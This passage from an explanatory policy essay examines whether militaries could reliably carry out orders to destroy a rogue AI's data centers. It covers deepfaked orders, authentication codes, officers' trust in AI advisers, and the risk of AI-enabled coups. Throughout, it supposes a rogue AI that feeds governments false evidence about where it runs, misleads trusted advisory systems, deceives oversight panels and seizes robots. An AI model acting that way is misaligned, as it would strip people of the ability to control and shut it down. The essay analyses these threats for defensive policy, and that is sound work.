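Later fakes aimed at countries at war had no known military effect either. In June 2023, hacked radio and television stations in Russian regions near Ukraine broadcast a fake speech in which President Vladimir Putin declared martial law and a general mobilization. The Kremlin quickly denied it. That November, fake videos showed General Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then commander of Ukraine's armed forces, turning against Zelensky.

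The best-documented successful deception was a fraud against the engineering firm Arup. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. A video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues removed the suspicion, and the employee sent about $25 million to the criminals. As a careful soldier might, the employee had looked for confirmation from familiar people, but it came through a channel the criminals controlled.

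#### How authentication helps

Armed forces protect important orders with authentication, a way of proving who sent a message, rather than relying on recognizing a face. The sender attaches a code that only someone with the right secret can produce, and the recipient checks it. American nuclear missile crews, for instance, compare a code in a launch order with one kept in a safe, and two officers must agree that they match.

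Suppose a colonel thinks that half of the dramatic orders sent in a crisis are fake. If he receives one by video alone, he has a 50% chance of being deceived. If every genuine order carries a valid code and only one fake in 1,000 does, a valid code reduces that chance to about 0.1%. But if he fears that the AI has broken into the system and that half of all fakes now carry a valid code, the chance is 33%. He may therefore hesitate even when the codes are secure, because he has heard that they aren't.

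Known fakes can therefore help an AI that never forges anything. Similar doubts arose in Gabon after President Ali Bongo had a stroke in 2018. The government released a New Year video of him that looked odd, and some of his opponents called it a deepfake. A week later, a group of soldiers seized the state radio station and attempted a coup, saying the speech had added to doubts about his fitness to rule. Later examinations found no sign that the video was fake. The soldiers may have just thought he looked ill, but the government's attempt to prove he was in charge had not convinced them.

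Even the best authentication code proves only that the president sent an order, not that the president's reasons for it are true. If an AI gave the government false evidence that it was running in a particular building, the order to destroy that building would still carry a valid code. Evidence can be confusing even when no one has faked it, as RAND's players found when they tried to work out who was attacking.

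Police officers and power company staff probably have weaker protection against fake orders than a missile crew, because they take many instructions by phone, radio or email. A government could instead send someone they know with a signed paper order, which would be hard for software to imitate but might take hours to arrive.

### Advice from machines

The Pentagon took up generative AI very quickly. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its workforce access to commercial AI models. According to a senior official cited in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026), 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform by September 2026, and about 500,000 were using AI almost every day. About 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when Trump's second term began. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one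 week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher figure from another briefing, so officials may be counting users in different ways.

*Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the expansion of GenAI.mil beyond Google's Gemini. If one model were slanted, an officer could at least compare its answer with another company's. Officials introduced the platform for back-office tasks, which still make up much of its use, and a slanted summary of a travel policy would not affect an order to destroy a data center. But the Pentagon also plans to put the most capable models on its secret and top-secret networks, where staff prepare the briefings that commanders rely on.

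The Maven Smart System, which is closer to combat, combines data from many sensors to help find targets. American forces reportedly used it extensively in the 2026 war against Iran. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. If such a system left a building off a list of targets, its users might never know to order an attack on it.

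Kahn and colleagues also tested how much future officers trust AI. They asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within a few seconds, then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst and let them change their answers. In the easier rounds, where cadets could check the answer against a guide, they switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for members of the public of similar age and education. The researchers estimated rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public when they counted only trials in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for other differences.

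Both groups rejected correct advice from the AI in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed incorrect advice. Rejecting correct advice could be just as serious in an AI emergency, because the first warning might well come from a monitoring model like the one OpenAI uses on its training runs. An officer who distrusts machines might dismiss that warning even if it were true, as Petrov dismissed a false one.

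The cadets' behavior is limited evidence of what a general would do. The cadets could check the adviser's answers against a picture, while a general who asks whether a data center holds a rogue AI may have nothing to check the answer against. The cadets were also more willing to change their answers when told that the adviser was well tested. Users would place the same trust in a rogue AI that had given them good advice for two years, and it would need to mislead them only once.

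People can corrupt a computer system's advice by feeding it bad information. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military AI, described a Soviet example in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. In the 1980s, a Soviet computer system collected possible signs of an American surprise attack. The KGB judged its agents on how much information they sent, so the agents sent worthless reports. An AI that could plant false reports might mislead a commander's software in the same way, even if the software worked properly.

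### Dependence on the target

An armed force may be reluctant to destroy a data center that it uses. In 2022 the Pentagon signed cloud computing contracts worth up to $9 billion with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Britain's defense ministry and a NATO agency signed agreements with Google in 2025. *Code, Command, and Conflict* (Mishra, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) finds that governments increasingly rely on private companies for the infrastructure and expertise behind military AI, which leaves national security partly dependent on those companies' business decisions.

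In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defense ministry after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The army kept operating, so a force can evidently withstand the loss of one supplier, at least when it has warning and can move its data elsewhere.

A force that depends on the infrastructure it is ordered to destroy might not want to obey, because it would lose its own maps, supply records or pay system. Or it might be willing but unable to obey, because the order, or the information needed to carry it out, passed through the machines it was supposed to destroy. A battalion near the site could still cut a cable with bolt cutters, which requires no AI or cloud services, but a strike on a distant site needs much more software.

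Some military versions of cloud services avoid this problem because they run in the force's own buildings, with no connection to the public internet, and would keep working if a commercial data center burned down. Published contract values don't measure how much of a force's work would stop if it lost its cloud service. A force could test this by switching off the service for a day during an exercise and counting the tasks its staff could no longer do.

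### When refusal protects a country

The discussion so far treats refusal as a weakness, but *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that AI could remove refusal as a check on power. Until now, anyone seizing power has needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers who might say no. With advanced AI, leaders could replace those people with systems loyal only to them. A very small group, or even one person, could then stage a coup, possibly in an established democracy.

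South Korea in 2024 is a good example of how soldiers' reluctance can protect against illegal orders, a protection some fear losing to obedient machines. Counterintelligence officers stalled outside the election commission, stopping to eat noodles, and helped defeat an illegal seizure of power. Obedient machines would not have stalled, and troops made reliably obedient for an AI emergency would also have obeyed the president that night.

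Some of the protection could disappear before robots replace any soldiers. If 20 people can do targeting work that once took 2,000, a leader who wants to misuse the system needs the consent of only 20. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers want people to stay in control of decisions, but that competition between armed forces will push towards faster, more automated fighting. He expected the full change to take decades. The growth of GenAI.mil suggests staff work could change much sooner.

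Replacing soldiers with robots to ensure obedience might not help a government against a rogue AI. Robots can't be frightened or confused by a minister's resignation, but the AI that the government wants to destroy might be able to take them over.

### Making a force reliable without helping a usurper

The ideal force would obey when an AI really is dangerous and refuse when a leader has invented the danger in order to seize power. A useful test for any reform is its effect in both situations. Harsher punishment fails this test because it makes soldiers more obedient in both.

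Independent evidence does better. Suppose that soldiers now obey 60% of the time in either situation, and that the country sets up an outside panel of engineers to examine the evidence. The panel confirms 90% of real threats and 10% of invented ones. Soldiers obey 95% of orders that it confirms and 20% of those that it doesn't. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Arrangement | Soldiers obey when the threat is real | Soldiers obey when a leader invented it |
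|---|---|---|
| No reform | 60% | 60% |
| Harsher punishment | 90% | 90% |
| Honest, competent panel | 88% | 28% |
| Panel under the leader's influence, confirming 60% of invented threats | 88% | 65% |
| Panel deceived by the AI, confirming only 30% of real threats | 43% | 28% |

An honest panel makes the force almost as reliable as harsher punishment does, and much less useful to a usurper. But once soldiers trust the panel, both the usurper and the AI have a reason to try to compromise it. If either succeeds, the country can end up worse off than with no panel. The members would therefore need to come from several institutions, work quickly, and have a way to examine the machines that doesn't depend on the suspect AI.

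Authentication stops outsiders and software from giving orders, but it doesn't stop a president who plans to stay in power illegally, because that president has valid codes. Requiring a second approval, for example from a judge or a senior legislator, would hinder such a president, but it would also give an AI another person to deceive or delay.

The danger also depends on the kind of order. A team that trains to shut down the national phone network would be extremely useful to a usurper, as Myanmar's army showed in 2021, while 30 engineers who train to cut the power at a short list of data centers would be little help in arresting a parliament. A government could therefore make the data center shutdown highly reliable while leaving more people able to refuse an order to shut down the phone network. The data center team would still be dangerous if its list included the servers of an election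 commission or a newspaper, so somebody other than the president should control the list.

Davidson and colleagues propose, among other safeguards against coups, that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, so that no one company could build a hidden loyalty into all of them. The same policy would make a force less dependent on any one AI, because soldiers could destroy a data center and still have other systems to use. This would help only if the providers were independent in practice. If their models all ran in the same building, destroying it would shut them all down.
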